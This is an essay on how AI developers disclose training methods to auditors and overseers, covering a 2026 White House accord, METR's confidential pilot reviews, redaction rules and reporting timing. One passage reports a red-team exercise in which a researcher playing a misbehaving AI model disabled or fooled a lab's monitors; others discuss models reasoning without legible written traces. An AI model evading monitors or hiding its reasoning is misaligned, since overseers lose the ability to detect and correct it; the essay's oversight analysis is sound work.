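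The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu describes the accord as formal self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

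*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed in December. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Neither the four layers nor the deadlines specify what an auditor may read or whether anyone outside the company will see the findings. A company's secrets therefore remain protected indefinitely unless its contract with its auditor provides otherwise.

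The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish the framework. Because it is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether it lets officials ask about training methods.

### METR's pilot with four companies

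METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how confidential disclosure can work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. Each company also provided non-public information, partly in reply to written questions, about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast it was making progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

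No company could veto the public report, but each could redact or anonymise any non-public fact about itself. As a courtesy, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. Until a company had approved its non-public facts for publication, it could also leave the pilot without METR telling anyone.

METR stated in a summary that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further information redacted by the companies was important to its conclusions. This is useful because readers learn, without seeing the hidden material, that it wouldn't change the verdict. They have to trust METR's judgement, though, and METR acknowledged the pressures on it. The companies removed some interesting supporting details, and METR set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction. METR also dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly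 relevant, and explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. One reader commented that METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations. The auditors that companies hire under the accord will presumably be paid, so they will have even more reason than METR to avoid offending a company that can replace them. A legal right to the information would reduce the pressure on both METR and the auditors.

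METR's *Progress Report* (2026) shows how secret facts can support a public conclusion. The companies told METR enough about their architectures for it to conclude that their best models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR published that conclusion but not the architectures. It also relied on statements that the companies had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Those statements do not rule out accidents like the one at Google.

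METR (2026) also describes how it protects what companies tell it. It uses six confidentiality levels and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry that appears on a meeting room's display. Even confirming that METR has no access to a model can reveal information by elimination. These precautions probably make leaks less likely, but they also isolate the people who know most, as Ajeya Cotra complained after the pilot.

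A statement about redactions doesn't cover what a company left out of the report. In 2026 METR reviewed the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report. The section had no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic only summarised, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The state laws have the same gap, because they require developers to justify redactions but not omissions. Stricter limits on redaction could therefore lead developers to write less, unless the rules also list the topics developers must cover.

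### Facts that are already public

The least controversial reform would be to stop developers from redacting what is already public. If methods spread within months, overseers would see most of a recipe within a year or two, with little harm to the developer. Defenders of secrecy have no strong reason to object, since developers could still redact methods that have stayed secret. Those who think overseers seldom need the recipe could fairly reply that the rule wouldn't help much, because overseers would mostly learn about old methods.

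It isn't always clear what counts as public, though. After DeepSeek published GRPO, anyone could read how the algorithm worked, but outsiders still didn't know whether OpenAI used it. A competitor that learned which published method the leading company had chosen could skip testing the alternatives. A company could therefore argue that its choice of a method was still secret even though the method itself was public.

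One solution is to let the company leave its choice of method out of public documents for a time, but require it to tell an overseer. The company would have to name the method and describe any important changes it had made. The overseer could read the other details in published papers, but the changes might still be secret.

### Questions instead of documents

Asking developers specific questions suits people who think an overseer seldom needs the full training method. Defenders of secrecy should like this approach too, because most of the answers would be almost useless to a rival, though an answer can still reveal that a new idea works.

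Advocates of openness can object, as Cotra did, that such questions cover only the dangers somebody has already thought of. An overseer could partly address this by adding an open question about what the company has changed in its training since the last model, and why. The answer might be two pages long and would sometimes contain a real secret, so the overseer would have to protect it more carefully than the other answers.

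METR's questions are increasingly about training. It ran a second exercise between August and October 2026, and its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing whether a developer's training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. A developer would find it hard to help with that analysis without describing some of its graders and penalties.

Answers can also be wrong without anyone lying. California and New York both ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. Both let developers amend safety incident reports when they learn more, but don't require them to. An overseer that relies on companies' answers needs a stronger rule that requires companies to correct an answer within days of finding that it was wrong. In a case like Google's, the overseer would then hear about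 the accidental penalty soon after the engineers did.

### Reading on site

An overseer that reads a training recipe on the company's premises and takes no copy has no archive for hackers to steal. On-site reading therefore suits recipes that could stay secret for years.

A disclosure rule can't stop inspectors from remembering what they read and taking it to a job at a rival of the developer they inspected. An overseer could make them promise to wait a year before joining a rival, but California courts generally wouldn't enforce that promise.

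On-site reading may be more trouble than it is worth for a method that rivals will have in a few months anyway. The overseer can't easily show a document to an outside expert or compare it with another company's, and few people can check the inspectors' conclusions.

Inspectors can learn more from a long stay than from documents. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic to test its monitoring played a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher also found that the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could have read the notes behind it. An inspector who spent as long with a training team could watch how the team responded when a model began to cheat, which might not be in a written recipe.

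### How soon to report

If methods spread quickly, an overseer should hear about them quickly too. Suppose a company adopts new methods evenly through the year and reports on them once, at the end. The average method is then six months old when the overseer reads about it. If rivals obtain each method after four months, they will have two-thirds of the methods before the overseer does. If they need eight months, they will have one-third. And if the company replaces each method after nine months, a quarter of the year's methods will be out of use by the time of the report.

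If developers reported every three months, the overseer would in both cases learn of every method before rivals did. The state laws already require quarterly summaries about internal use, but they let developers go a year between reviews of their published frameworks. Anyone who argues that secrecy is pointless because rivals catch up within months should therefore also object to annual reporting.

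Defenders of secrecy will object that prompt disclosure gives an overseer more time to leak a method. They might accept it more readily if the overseer had to keep the report confidential for some time before publication. A developer may also not know at first whether an idea is valuable. If a company like OpenAI reported every one of its hundreds of projects, the overseer would have trouble finding the important ones.

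A better rule would require disclosure when the company decides to use a method to train a model that it plans to sell or use widely itself. The rule could also require prompt reports only for changes that affect safety, such as a new way of grading the model's reasoning or an architecture that lets the model reason more without writing. That would satisfy most people who think overseers seldom need the whole training recipe. But the company would have to judge which changes affect safety, and the overseer would need a way to check those judgments, such as occasionally reviewing the full list of changes.

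### Redactions that expire

Under the current laws, a redaction stays in place unless someone acts to remove it. A rule could instead end each redaction after 12 months unless the developer renewed it. To renew it, a responsible employee would have to confirm to the overseer that the method was still secret and explain why it was still valuable.

American chemicals law offers a partial precedent. Under the 2016 amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act, many confidentiality claims expire after ten years unless the company substantiates them again. But the Act exempts specific information about manufacturing processes, the chemical industry's closest equivalent to a training recipe, from this limit, so Congress evidently thought that some know-how could deserve longer protection. A ten-year limit would also be useless for AI, because most methods are out of date long before then.

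If the diffusion argument is right, developers would let most of their redactions lapse because they could no longer truthfully renew them. If some secrets last, developers could keep renewing the redactions that protect them. The rule's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on how fast methods spread. It helps less if overseers never needed the hidden passages. A redacted method might also be obsolete by the time the redaction lapses, so an overseer would still need to see it in confidence at the start.

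Companies might renew every redaction to be safe. An overseer could discourage this by checking a random sample of renewals against published papers and fining companies for claims they could not support. The fines would have to be much larger than New York's. Martinez also notes that developers often use other firms' proprietary information under confidentiality agreements. A developer that no longer cared about a secret might let its redaction lapse, even though the secret belonged to a supplier that still wanted it protected. The supplier would need notice and a chance to ask for renewal.

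The renewals would also provide data that nobody has now on how long methods stay secret. Suppose developers redact 100 methods, let 70 redactions lapse after one year and 20 after two, and renew the other ten again. The overseer would know that about a tenth of the methods were still secret after two years. That count would include methods no outsider had heard of, which published cases leave out. The record would overstate how long secrets last if companies renewed too freely, but it would be much better than a handful of anecdotes.

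### Sorting methods by shelf life

Developers could also give stricter protection to the methods they expect to stay valuable longest. This could greatly reduce the harm from leaks, since most of the expected loss comes from the few methods that would otherwise stay secret for years.

But sorting secrets requires predicting how long each will last, and companies may be bad at this. If OpenAI really thought other companies already knew about its reasoning method, it would have put one of its most valuable secrets in the least protected class. Companies also have a reason to overstate how long a secret will last, since a label of "long-lived" would give overseers less access.

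A quota would make developers decide which secrets they valued most, for example by letting each give the strictest protection to only one method in ten. The number would be arbitrary, and a company with two exceptional secrets would suffer, but the overseer wouldn't need to judge the secrets' commercial value. The overseer could also compare each company's labels with what happened later, and give less weight to the predictions of companies that were often wrong.

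Overseers should be able to see methods in every class, and a method's class should affect only how they see it. A new architecture could be both a company's most valuable secret and the change that makes its next model harder to monitor. If overseers couldn't see methods in the strictest class, companies could hide the ones that overseers most needed to examine.

### One method under each rule

To compare the options, suppose a company starts using a new reinforcement learning method in month 0 and releases the first model trained with it in month 10. In one case, a rival discovers the method independently and publishes it in month 14, which is close to what happened with OpenAI's reasoning method. In the other, no rival finds it until month 60.

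The table shows how much exclusive use the company should expect to lose through the overseer. For illustration, we assume that an overseer holding the method leaks it once every 20 years on average, and that every leak reaches a rival that can use it immediately. For specific questions, we also assume that the leaked answers would help a rival a quarter as much as the method itself. The figure for on-site reading doesn't account for what inspectors remember.

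| Rule | When the overseer learns of the method | Expected loss if a rival publishes in month 14 | Expected loss if a rival publishes in month 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws as they stand | When a rival publishes, unless the company volunteers it | None | None |
| No redaction of public facts | When a rival publishes | None | None |
| Confidential annual report, due in month 12 | Month 12 | 6 hours | 4.5 months |
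| Confidential report within two months | Month 2 | 9 days | 6.5 months |
| The same report, made public in month 22 | Month 2 | 9 days | 39 months |
| The same report, with a redaction the company can renew | Month 2 | 9 days | 6.5 months |
| Specific questions | Month 2, but only the answers | 2 days | 7 weeks |
| Reading on site for one month | Month 2 | 1.5 days | 1 week |
| Correct sorting by shelf life | Month 2 | 9 days for a full report | 1 week for reading on site |

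If a rival is going to publish in month 14, the company loses at most nine days of exclusive use under any of these rules. But the choice of rule matters a great deal to the overseer. Suppose the method makes the model's written reasoning less reliable. An overseer that learns this in month 2 has eight months to develop other tests before the release, while one that waits for the annual report learns of it two months after customers have started using the model. Waiting for the annual report gives the company about nine more days of exclusive use but delays the overseer's warning by ten months.

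If no rival finds the method until month 60, automatic publication in month 22 would make the company lose more than three years of exclusive use, nearly all of it because of the publication date itself. The option to renew would remove that part of the loss. The company would still expect to lose six and a half months if the overseer keeps a copy for years, but only about a week if the overseer reads the method on site.

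In month 2, nobody knows which version of the story will come true. That favours having the overseer read the method on site early, because the expected loss is small in either version. The overseer could then ask the company for a short written answer on whatever affects safety, and keep that answer instead of the method. When the company publishes its report on the model in month 10, it could black out the method until month 22. If a rival has published the method by then, the company has no grounds to renew the redaction. If not, it can renew each year until month 60.

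Inspectors' memories could make on-site reading riskier than the table suggests. Suppose the method is half as likely to leak through their memories as from a filed copy at any given time, and that this risk lasts until the rival publishes. The expected loss then rises to about four and a half days in the first version and about three and a half months in the second. On-site reading would still be safer than filing a report, but by much less, and where the inspectors went to work next would matter a good deal.

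The company might also describe the method so vaguely in its public report that it had nothing to redact, and the expiry date would then have no effect. To prevent this, the rules would have to require an entry on reinforcement learning in every report, even if the first public version was mostly redacted.

The first place to try such terms may be the contracts that the six signatories of the White House accord are due to sign with their auditors by 31 December 2026. A contract could give the auditor a right to read training records on site, require the company to correct wrong answers, and let the auditor publish a statement on redactions, as METR did. The accord doesn't require any of these terms, so the companies would have to agree to each one.
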